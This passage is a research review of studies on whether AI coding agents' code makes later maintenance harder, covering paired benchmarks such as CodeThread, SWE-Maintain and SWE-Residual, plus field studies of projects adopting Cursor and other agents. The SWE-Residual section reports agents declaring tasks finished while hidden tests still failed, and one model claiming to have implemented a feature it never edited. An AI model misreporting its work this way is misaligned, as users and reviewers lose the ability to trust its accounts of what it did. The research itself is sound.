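Replaying a project's history shows that agents do worse when they start from their own earlier work, but it doesn't show why. The earlier work may have a bug or a missing feature that makes one of its tests already fail when the next task starts, which is an inherited test failure. Or the earlier work may pass its tests but still be harder to build on, which is code debt. A team can catch inherited test failures by rerunning the old tests after every change. Avoiding code debt takes better code or a reviewer who can spot the debt.

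Two studies from 2026 compared building on agent code with building on human code, using almost the same design. In both, an agent does the same task twice with the same tests, starting once from the developers' code and once from code that an agent wrote. Patel and colleagues found that agent code can pass its tests and still make the next task harder. But Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found no measurable harm from agent code that passes its tests, and traced nearly all the harm they did find to tests that were already failing.

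### Rewriting functions before the next task

Patel and colleagues call their method CodeThread. It starts from existing benchmark tasks, each of which has a bug report or feature request, the developers' solution and a set of tests. For each task, they did the following:

1. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the task would later change, and kept the functions' names and parameters.
2. A language model wrote a description of what the deleted code did, and an agent filled the functions in again from that description.
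3. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the original code passed and still failed the tests for the coming task.
4. An agent then did the original task twice, once on the agent's version of the functions and once on the developers' version.

The third step ensures that both versions get the same test results and that the agent's version hasn't accidentally solved the next task.

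The 1,377 tasks came from four benchmarks covering 78 repositories and 10 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every task once from each starting version. The largest drop, 13.1 percentage points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer changes that often span several files. The model solved 45.2% of the tasks on human code and 32.0% on agent code.

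The exceptions are less informative than they look. Claude did 6.2 points better on agent code in FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, but only 16 of the FeatBench tasks were usable for all four models, so 6.2 points is one task. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on the same benchmark is two tasks. Adding up the tasks across all four benchmarks gives a steadier picture:

| Model | Solved on human code (of 406) | Solved on agent code (of 406) | Difference in points |
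|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

Across all four models, the share of tasks solved fell 5.5 points, from 51.2% to 45.8%. GPT-5 showed no overall drop. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

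The filter in the third step limits what these results show. It removed agent versions that broke something, which are the agents' worst work, and versions that happened to solve the coming task as well, which may be some of their best. Patel and colleagues say the filter kept a large majority of tasks. But their full results cover only 754 of the 1,377 tasks for MiniMax and 704 for GLM, and they ran the other models on a smaller set of tasks to save money. The measured penalty therefore applies only to about half of the agents' rewrites.

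### What the rewritten functions got wrong

Across all models and benchmarks, the two starting versions led to different results in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on human code in 292 of them and only on agent code in 162. Patel and colleagues found that the feature of the agent's starting code that most clearly separated these two groups was a change in how a function checked its inputs or handled errors.

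The effect has an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no effect. For example, if 60% of the split results favoured human code without such a change (odds of 1.5 to 1), about 73% would favour it with one (odds of 2.7 to 1). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 2.92, so the effect could be small. A language model sorted the changes into types. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 on whether the change concerned inputs and errors. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

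Some of the changes would be hard to notice in review:

- In a C program, the developers' version of a function that moves a slot returned zero when the move failed, so the caller knew. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on.
- In a Go program, the developers' version stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a process is alive. On the same path, the agent's version returned without storing it, and the later task got an empty date.
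- In a TypeScript interface, the agent added a `disabled` property to a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. In the follow-on task, the agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine tests for the new task failed.

The agent in the TypeScript case copied its own earlier mistake, as the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments copied security flaws. These are all faults in behaviour, though, and tests for the right behaviour would have caught them. They count as code debt only because nobody had written those tests.

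It is uncertain how much such changes contribute to the failures overall. Patel and colleagues took the cases where only the human version succeeded, excluded those where the agent's functions were equivalent to the originals or differed only in style, and had a language model examine the remaining 262. The altered behaviour was usually still present after the follow-on task, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 cases (20.6%) and judged 195 failures to be unrelated.

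Random variation between runs could explain most of the unrelated failures. Chance alone would favour agent code about as often as human code, so the 162 results that favoured agent code suggest that a similar number of the 292 favouring human code were also due to chance. That leaves about 130 to explain, and the 54 traced failures would account for about two-fifths of them. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that altered behaviour matters more than 20.6% implies.

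### SWE-Maintain: continuing from the agent's own changes

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects, rather than having agents rewrite deleted code. The agent makes each change in a fresh session. It makes the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The researchers first replayed the developers' patches to check that each one kept the tests from earlier changes passing. If an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause is therefore something the agent did or left undone.

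One experiment compared 1,996 pairs of results from five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each run with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on human code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the agents building on their own changes did 1.8 points better, so random variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

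The gap is about a quarter of the 22-point gap that Jin and colleagues found between the same two modes. One likely reason is that they chose bugs whose fixes overlap in the same files, functions or classes. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes are functionally independent of the earlier ones, and only 122 touch a file that an earlier change touched.

If all the earlier tests must also pass, the gap grows to 14.0 points (33.6% versus 19.6%). Part of this larger gap comes from how the measure is defined, because an old failure counts against every later step until the agent repairs it. The 5.6-point gap is better evidence that the inherited code hindered the agent.

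Agents that succeeded on both versions used only about 3% more tokens when they built on their own changes, except OpenHands, which used 19% more. Building on their own changes mainly lowered the agents' chance of success, so a team that tracked only the cost of its successful tasks would miss this effect.

Pan and colleagues say that the effect compounds, because the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. But the agent builds on one of its own earlier changes at the second change and on two at the third. If each earlier change added 4 points, the gap at the third would be 8. The measured gap is slightly smaller, so it is what we would expect if the effects only added up. Two measurements in each sequence are too few to rule out faster growth later.

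### Two cases from SWE-Maintain

In the parse_crontab project, which reads schedules for recurring jobs, the first task was to make the `CronTab` class work under Python 3. The old code used `xrange`, which Python 3 lacks. The developers added a few lines at the top of the file that made `xrange` mean its Python 3 equivalent throughout the file and defined which types count as numbers. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced the old names only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one.

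Later commits to the project added code that relied on the developers' definitions. When the agent was then asked to add support for `sun` as the end of a weekday range, it succeeded on the developers' version. On its own version, the code from those commits referred to names that didn't exist, and 8 of the 10 tests crashed for reasons unrelated to the task.

This is the study's best example of code debt, because the agent's change passed two rounds of tests before it led to a crash. The agent patched a single function, while a file-wide definition would have protected later code too. But the crash also depended on the benchmark's design, which placed code written by developers who had the definitions into a file without them. In an ordinary project, whoever added that code would probably have seen it crash immediately and fixed the missing names.

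The python_unidiff project reads diffs, the text format that lists the changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to add a helper that reads a diff from a string. The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, which makes it behave like an open file. The agent used `splitlines()`, which cuts the string into lines and drops the newline characters. The agent's version failed tests that the agent never saw.

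The next task was to let the main class accept strings directly. The same agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier helper, used `splitlines()` again and failed in the same way.

Pan and colleagues count the unidiff case as an inherited test failure because a test was already failing when the second task began. But the agent couldn't see that test. The existing code misled the agent, and copying that code spread the fault. The failing test was evidence of a fault in the code, so "failing tests" and "bad code" are not always alternatives.

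### Is the debt failing tests or bad code?

Pan and colleagues conclude that it is mostly failing tests, because the cost nearly disappears when they look only at starting points that passed all the earlier tests:

| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass: human start | Same measure: agent start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
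| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass, new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 points | 54.3% | 57.0% |

About 68% of the starting points (1,349 pairs) already failed some earlier test, and these account for roughly 102 of the 112 tasks that agents lost overall by building on their own changes. The loss in this benchmark is clearly concentrated where tests were already failing, but it is less clear whether this shows that agents' code is otherwise fine.

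Much of the "debt" that agents inherit is unfinished work. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task started without that feature. Another 26% involved missing or mismatched names and function signatures, and Pan and colleagues could not classify 9%. In the remaining 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower from this last group of starting points, a loss of only about 23 tasks. By the same arithmetic, about 80 of the 112 lost tasks came from starting points where the previous work was missing, used different names or failed for unclear reasons.

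Some of it may also reflect the weaker systems. Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps instead of working in a loop, solved only 11% of the later tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash even when it started from the developers' code. A team would be unlikely to keep using such an agent.

The agents also couldn't run the tests they were failing, because the tests stayed hidden at every step. The median instruction was only 24 words long. In most real projects, the tests for a finished feature go into the repository, where the next agent can run them, and Pan and colleagues recommend this practice. With visible tests, agents would probably have fixed some of the failures immediately, so 68% is likely to overstate how often the next agent in a well-run project would start from broken code. The 1.9% in the table also doesn't show that agents refuse to repair old faults, since nobody had told them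 about any.

The group where all the earlier tests pass contains only sequences where the agent had already done well, and these were easier in general. Starting from the developers' code, agents met the stricter standard in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% in the group with failures. Comparing the two versions of the same task removes this difference in difficulty, but it does not show what would happen on harder tasks, where an agent might pass the tests with a solution that is awkward to extend.

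Whether the disadvantage vanishes also depends on the measure. Agents in this group did 2.7 points better on agent code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1) when a task counted as solved only if the earlier tests still passed. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse on agent code (−3.8 to +1.6). That interval includes a penalty of 3 points, which would be more than half of the overall 5.6.

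Finally, the changes were small. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changed 17 lines in one file. A 17-line change can add little bad design, and the effects of that design have little time to appear in two rounds of changes. Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep the earlier tests passing instead of reviewing agent code for structural drift. The advice to keep the tests passing is well supported, but the advice to skip structural review extrapolates from one or two small later changes to projects that may go through thousands.

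### Agents rarely repair unfinished work, even when asked to

The agents in SWE-Maintain received only the new instruction at each step. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would repair the earlier work if the request covered it. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although some of its hidden tests still failed. They then gave another agent the original request and the unfinished work, without mentioning the earlier attempt, and compared its results with those it got when starting from scratch.

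All five models did much worse when continuing unfinished work than when starting from scratch. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol solved 65.6% of the tasks from scratch and 33.5% from the unfinished work, while GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 68.9% to 15.4%. The drops ranged from 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the median unfinished attempt in this set already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

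The agents were able to do the missing parts when they started from scratch, passing 73% to 88% of the tests that the unfinished work failed, depending on the model. When they inherited the unfinished work, they passed only 14% to 48% of those tests. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent uses the existing work to judge what remains instead of checking that work against the request.

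In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. The model had passed all 11 when it did the task from scratch. With the inherited code, it inspected the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and stopped without editing a file. In its final message, it reported that it had implemented the feature.

The pattern fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents usually leave an incorrect fix alone. It also strengthens Pan and colleagues' case that unfinished work hinders later work, although here the agents resumed the same task instead of starting a new one. GPT-6 Sol was a partial exception. It named the fault in the earlier work in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other models, but it often failed to repair the fault, and its success rate still halved.

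All of the unfinished work in the experiment came from agents, so the results don't show whether the same models would have been more critical of a person's half-finished attempt.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Patel and colleagues' overall gap of 5.5 points is almost the same as Pan and colleagues' 5.6, but this seems to be a coincidence. Patel and colleagues had already removed the agent code that failed its tests, which is where Pan and colleagues found nearly all of the penalty. The 5.5 points should therefore be compared with Pan and colleagues' group where the earlier tests pass. A penalty of that size on the new task lies outside that group's confidence interval, so the two results do differ.

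Overlap between consecutive tasks is unlikely to explain the difference on its own. In CodeThread, the next task always changes the functions that the agent has just written, while in SWE-Maintain it often changes other code. More overlap might give hidden faults more chances to cause trouble. But in Pan and colleagues' data, when the earlier changes passed their tests, an agent was more likely to succeed only on its own version if its earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed.

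A better explanation is how much the agent had to decide for itself. In CodeThread, it rewrote entire functions from a description, so it had to choose every input check and every response to an error. The description could easily omit details that other code relied on. In SWE-Maintain, the agent usually changed a few lines of an existing function and left the developers' checks as they were.

SWE-Maintain's hidden tests also target the behaviour that the agent added, whereas CodeThread relies on the tests that the project had before the next bug report or feature request. Those tests missed the behaviour that the next task was about, so they may have covered little of the functions that the agent rewrote. If so, much of what Patel and colleagues measured is the same kind of fault that Pan and colleagues found, but with no test to reveal it.

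The models may also matter. Patel and colleagues used older models, and the penalty ranged from 0 to 9.6 points across them. Pan and colleagues used only two models, so a difference between models could easily be mistaken for a difference between the studies.

Researchers could test whether undetected faults in agent code explain the gap. They could add tests to CodeThread that record how the original functions handle bad input and errors, drop the agent versions that fail them, and measure the gap again. If the gap remained, some other property of agent code would be making it harder to build on.

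Both designs also share a weakness, because they compare the original code only with replacements written by agents. The developers wrote the later changes, and most of the tests, for a program that contained their own code. A second person who rewrote the same functions from a short description might lose the same details an agent does. Until a study includes replacements written by people, we can't say how much of the penalty is due to an agent having written the code.

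### Static metrics did not predict the failures

Patel and colleagues compared the two starting versions on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, lines of logic and Halstead volume, which measures size by counting the operators and values in the code. They found that these usual measures of code quality don't explain the gap. All four odds ratios for the starting code were between 0.92 and 1.03, very close to no effect, but the intervals are wide. The one for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Measures of size and complexity also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in one model.

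One measure of size did matter, the number of lines the agent added during the follow-on task. When the agent added more lines on agent code than on human code, the human version was more likely to be the one that succeeded (odds ratio 1.88). Long edits may be a sign that the agent was struggling. Together, all the features explained little of the variation (pseudo-R² of 0.069, a rough measure of fit in which 0 means no explanatory power).

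Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its extra lines, the complexity of the changed code and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None of the six predicted when agent code that passed its tests would make the next task fail. There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could have missed a large effect. The interval for the number of dependent parts, for instance, includes both a one-third reduction in the odds of failure and a more than fivefold increase.

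Among the tasks that agents failed when building on the developers' code, they were more likely to succeed when building on their own code if their earlier change was simpler than the developers'. This evidence is weak because it rests on 53 successes and is one of 24 relationships that Pan and colleagues tested, but it is a reason not to conclude that complexity never matters.

*SlopCodeBench* fits the same pattern, as it found a near-zero correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate. The main counterexample is *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), which compared CodeScene's Code Health score with AI models' ability to refactor code without changing its behaviour. Medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same trend but broke less code overall.

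The two kinds of result can both be right. Refactoring a file means working directly on its structure, so a tangled file makes the job harder. Patel and colleagues instead compared two versions of the same functions, and the versions may have differed only slightly in complexity. Their result shows that small differences in structure don't predict which version will fail, but not that an agent would do equally well in a clean codebase and a terrible one. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* also leaves that question open, because it had too few samples with a Code Health score below 7 out of 10.

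### When people build on AI-assisted code

Neither Patel and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues asked people to extend agent code, so their studies don't show whether agents create more work for human developers. The closest experiment, in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

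The second group took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the other code. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The average Code Health of the finished programs was almost the same, at 8.49 for AI-assisted starting code and 8.44 for the rest. Test coverage and the participants' ratings of their own productivity did not differ significantly either.

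Borg and colleagues planned for 128 participants in the second phase but got 75, which gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, a 57% chance of detecting a medium one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The timing was also imprecise, because about half of the participants in the whole experiment did not finish in one sitting and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates. The result is good evidence against a dramatic slowdown, but the study could have missed a penalty like the 5.5 points in CodeThread.

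The one sign of extra complexity was in methods with too many branches, which Code Health flags as complex. The researchers set a strict threshold for this because the program was small. Participants made the problem worse in 55% of the programs that started from AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others. The AI-assisted code tended to put several cases in one method, and people extending it often added another case. But it also offered more opportunities for cleanup, and participants removed such problems from it more often (20% against 9%).

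The experiment predates most of the tools this debate is about. Borg and colleagues collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, when developers mainly used AI to complete lines or answer questions. They saw no participant hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. They also had developers build only on solutions that passed the acceptance tests, so the study, like CodeThread, leaves out plainly broken code.

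A repeat with today's agents would be valuable, because people still seem to do most of the maintenance on agent code in open-source projects. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, studied more than 1,000 files in 100 popular repositories and found that people made the large majority of later changes to AI-generated files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people made 88.6% of the commits that modified code from agents working under supervision, and 85.7% of those that modified code from Devin, an agent that works more independently.

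Sawada and colleagues also found that AI-generated files needed changes less often than human-written ones. The most common change was a new feature in AI-generated files and a bug fix in human-written files. The AI-generated files may have had fewer faults, but it is equally possible that agents wrote less important files that fewer people used. The study compared different files in different parts of a project, so it couldn't hold the task constant as the paired experiments did.

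## Observation of repositories after teams adopt agents

Experiments can hold the task fixed, but most stop after a few changes. Real projects continue for years, and thousands have started using coding agents since 2024, so researchers can study what happened to their code afterwards. However, teams choose whether and when to adopt an agent, and those that do may differ from those that don't.

### Difference-in-differences

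Comparing a project before and after adoption isn't enough, because most software gets bigger and more complex anyway. Difference-in-differences deals with this by also tracking projects that did not adopt the tool:

1. Find projects that adopted an agent, and the month in which each one did.
2. Find projects that did not adopt one but had a similar age, activity and growth beforehand.
3. Measure how much each group changed over the same months.
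4. Subtract the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change.

Suppose the adopters' warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 on average, while the non-adopters' rise from 800 to 960. The non-adopters' count grew by 20%, so without the tool the adopters' count would presumably have reached 1,200. The actual count is 25% higher than that, so the method estimates that the tool increased warnings by 25%, not 50%.

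This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same percentage if nobody had adopted the tool, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed at similar rates in the months before adoption. The check can't detect other changes that begin in the same month as adoption. If a team wins a big customer and adopts an agent to meet the deadline, researchers using this method will attribute all the rushed code to the agent.

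Projects also adopt the tool in different months. Older versions of the method sometimes compared late adopters with early adopters, whose code the tool had already changed. Newer versions fit a model only to months when a project did not yet have the tool, and use it to predict what the adopters' figures would have been without the tool. They then subtract the prediction from the actual figures.

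### How researchers detect adoption

Researchers infer when teams adopted agents from traces in their repositories, because they can't ask thousands of teams. One trace is a configuration file, such as `.cursorrules` for the AI code editor Cursor or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Another is a commit trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that names the agent as co-author. Tools that only suggest the next few lines as a person types leave neither trace.

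Each kind of trace used to detect agents misses many cases. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Claude Code appears mostly in commits and OpenAI's Codex mostly in pull requests, so the mix of agents that researchers find depends on which of the two they search. Configuration files show that somebody set up the tool, but not that anyone still uses it. Of 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had commits with signs of Claude.

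Errors in classifying projects as adopters or non-adopters tend to shrink the measured effect, because some projects labeled adopters hardly use the tool and some labeled non-adopters use it without leaving a trace. Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI tools in 8 of the 90 projects they had originally matched as non-adopters.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It followed both groups until August 2025. Half of the adopters had three or fewer contributors, so the results mostly describe small teams.

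Adopters produced code much faster, but only briefly. In the first month, they added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made only 14.5% more commits, and after that neither measure was significantly higher than expected. The decline in quality lasted, with SonarQube warnings 30% higher than expected over the whole period after adoption and cognitive complexity, added up over the codebase, 42% higher.

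How far to trust the quality figures depends on the version of the method. He and colleagues ran three and reported all of them:

| Measure | Main method (predicts from months without the tool) | Older standard method | Separate estimate for each month's adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |

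All three methods show that adopters added more code, but the last finds no loss of quality. He et al. suggest that it splits the projects into groups too small to reveal a real effect. Small groups can't be the full explanation, because the method's 95% interval for complexity runs from roughly −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%. The main method also adjusts for things that Cursor may have changed, such as the size of the codebase and the number of contributors, and there is no consensus on whether such adjustments help. The 42% estimate is therefore much less certain than its small margin of error (about 8 points) indicates.

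Some of the decline may also reflect having more code. In a second model that accounted for codebase size and the previous month's level of each measure, adoption had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because holding the previous month's complexity fixed excludes increases from earlier months.

In a sample of the adopters' warnings, the largest increases were in naming, leftover code, complexity and style. Warnings about logic errors and security rose much less.

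### Did the extra complexity slow the projects down?

He and colleagues also tested whether complexity in one month reduced the amount of code that a project added in the next. This is the most direct field evidence on whether decay feeds back into later work. In simplified form, their model is:

log(lines added next month) = a × log(lines added this month) + b × (uses Cursor) + c × log(complexity this month) + other factors

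The other factors include codebase size, permanent differences between projects, and events that affect every project in the same month. If complexity slows projects down, c should be negative.

A plain regression could give the wrong answer here, because a busy month adds both lines and complexity. He and colleagues therefore predicted each project's current complexity from its complexity two and three months earlier, which later work can't have caused, and used only the predicted part.

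They found that c was −0.72 for complexity, and −0.59 when they used warnings instead. Both are highly significant. With c at −0.72, a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines the next month. (The paper's text says 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficient in its results.)

The effect is too small to explain why the speed gain disappeared. A 42% rise in complexity cuts the next month's lines added by 22% (1.42 to the power of −0.72 is 0.78). In the same model, using Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.8, so adopters should still have added more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have had to rise more than fourfold to cancel the gain, or about threefold by the paper's own figure, and He et al. consider such a rise unlikely.

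Their other explanation is that developers got excited about Cursor, became frustrated with it and stopped using it. In support, they found that the speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration. But somebody was working on the project in those months, so we would expect more code anyway.

The test has other weaknesses:

- It pools adopters with non-adopters. It shows that complexity tends to slow projects in general, but not that complexity written by an agent slows a team that uses an agent.
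- Lines added is a poor measure of progress. A team that responds to a messy codebase by spending a month simplifying it adds few lines, and the model counts this as a slowdown.
- Old complexity may affect later work in ways the model leaves out. Suppose a team builds a big feature in March, which raises complexity, and then has little left to do by June. The model would blame the complexity for the quiet June. The statistical check on this approach compares the two earlier months with each other, so it can miss a flaw that both of them share.

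Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that decay accelerates. He and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle, but in the links they measured, Cursor leads to more code, more code brings more complexity, and more complexity leads to less new code, which should slow the growth in complexity. Lehman described human projects in much the same way. For decay to accelerate, a slowed-down team would also have to start writing worse code, perhaps by taking more shortcuts to keep up, and the model doesn't test this. The result does support the claim that decay slows later work.

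### Autonomous agents and editor assistants

Cursor began as an editor in which a person accepts or rejects suggestions, and its agent became the default only in February 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studies tools that open whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It dates adoption from a project's first agent pull request and includes only projects with at least ten. It separates 401 projects with no sign of an AI editor from 117 that had used one before their first agent pull request.

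| Measure, average after adoption | No AI editor | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents sped up projects only if they were the first AI tool, but complexity rose both in these projects and in those that already used an AI editor. By the sixth month, the projects that already used an AI editor were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected, which would be consistent with complexity slowing development.

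However, the figures for this group are based on only 73 comparison projects, and the group's complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. Agents can't have caused that part of the increase. The editors may have, or the projects may already have been developing differently from the non-adopters. The two groups also overlap, because the editors counted as earlier tools include Cursor, which had its own agent.

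In the projects without an AI editor, complexity was about 49% higher than expected by the fifth month, yet after six months the projects were still adding far more code than expected. If the coefficient from the Cursor projects applied here, that much complexity would cut new lines by about 25%, but a gain this large could easily hide such a cut. These projects therefore neither confirm nor rule out that complexity slows later development, but they do show that a large rise in complexity doesn't have to end the speed gain within half a year.

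Neither study found a significant change in the share of duplicated lines, although copied code accounted for nearly all of the growth in verbosity in *SlopCodeBench*. One reason may be that SonarQube usually counts code as duplicated only if at least ten statements in a row, or 100 tokens, match. It would usually miss a function that an agent rewrote in slightly different words. The share also stays flat if new code has the same proportion of duplicated lines as old code.

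### Why the architecture looked unchanged

Larsen and Moghaddam used the same approach to look for damage to the links between a system's modules. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. The adopters' codebases grew 12.8% more than expected (p = 0.003) but contained only 1.1% more architectural smells than expected (p = 0.82). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the codebases had grown.

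Messy functions may not lead to messy architecture. An agent can add a dozen branches to a function without adding an import, which makes the function more complex but leaves the module structure unchanged. To create a circular dependency, it has to make one package depend on another that already depends on it, directly or indirectly. Zhu, Xu and colleagues also found that agents tend to follow the code nearest to their task. In an established project, that code usually respects the existing boundaries. Larsen and Moghaddam similarly suggest that agents write more complex code inside modules while leaving the connections between them alone, but they did not test this.

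Another possibility is that the damage takes longer than six months to appear. Architectural smells hardly change from month to month, and nearly all of the variation in smell density in this sample was between projects. In the sixth month, code growth still exceeded smell growth by a widening margin. But unstable dependencies, where a package relies on one less stable than itself, rose by 5.8%. That could be an early sign of trouble, but it could also be chance, because it was the strongest result of four tests and did not stay significant after correction for multiple testing.

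The result is also less precise than "unchanged" suggests. The 95% interval for the change in the number of smells runs from −8% to +11%, so the count alone doesn't rule out that smells increased almost as fast as the code grew. Arcan, the tool that detects the smells, failed on 24 projects, mostly the largest ones, where architecture probably matters most.

The difference between code and architecture may not be real, because the rise in complexity comes from projects written mostly in TypeScript, Python and JavaScript, while the architectural result comes from Java, and nobody has yet applied both measures to the same projects. Larsen and Moghaddam also argue that quality per line fell in the Cursor projects, because warnings rose 30% while lines of code rose 28.6%. These figures aren't comparable, because the first covers all the warnings in the codebase and the second covers only the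 lines added each month.

### Fixes after the merge

A more direct sign of trouble is a change that later needs repair. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that fixed merged work by five agents in popular open-source projects. They searched for bug fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files, then used a language model to judge whether each one repaired the specific earlier change. A person rechecked a sample of the model's positive judgements and found that 90% were right.

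Over the same period, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes, a modest drawback if agents also make many more changes. The work dates from the first half of 2025, so current agents may do better.

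The comparison controls for the repository but not the task, and people may give agents different kinds of work. It also mostly captures bugs that somebody notices quickly, since half of the fixes arrived within a week. It would miss a shortcut that makes a later feature harder to build.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent changes, and people opened 27.4%. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Codex, probably in a new session. The figures show who wrote the fixes, but not who found the faults. Sawada and colleagues found that people made most later changes to AI-generated files. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes in the first month, when whoever directed the agent may simply have asked it to try again.

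### Problems in AI-written commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits marked as made with an AI tool, from 6,299 repositories. They found 484,366 new problems, 89.3% of them code smells. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problems, and those commits averaged more than 17 each.

The most common problem was an error handler that catches too much. In one commit to the ArchiveBox project, Claude Code wrote code that loaded a data file and ignored any error, so a missing or corrupt file would go unnoticed. This is the same kind of shortcut as the `getattr` example. The project fixed it within hours.

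The agents' commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), so the totals don't support the idea that every AI commit makes the code a little worse. But the commits added about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed, and they added more correctness problems, such as undefined variables, than they fixed.

In the latest version of each repository, 22.7% of the problems were still there. Problems more than nine months old had survived about as often as those less than three months old (22.8% compared with 21.3%). If teams cleaned up at a steady rate, fewer of the oldest problems would remain. Teams may either fix a problem early or leave it, but commits from different periods may also have introduced different kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues also count a problem as resolved if somebody deletes the file containing it.

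The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, but this reflects the number of AI commits more than decay, since nearly half of the commits came from the last three months of the data. Liu and colleagues have no human commits for comparison because they couldn't be sure that any commit was purely human, as people often use AI without leaving a trace. We therefore don't know whether 22.7% is high.

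They also cite *Coding on Copilot*, a report by GitClear that found "downward pressure on code quality" in data from 2023. GitClear sells code analytics, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The data also predate agents that edit whole repositories, so the report provides little evidence about those agents.

### A company that doubled its output

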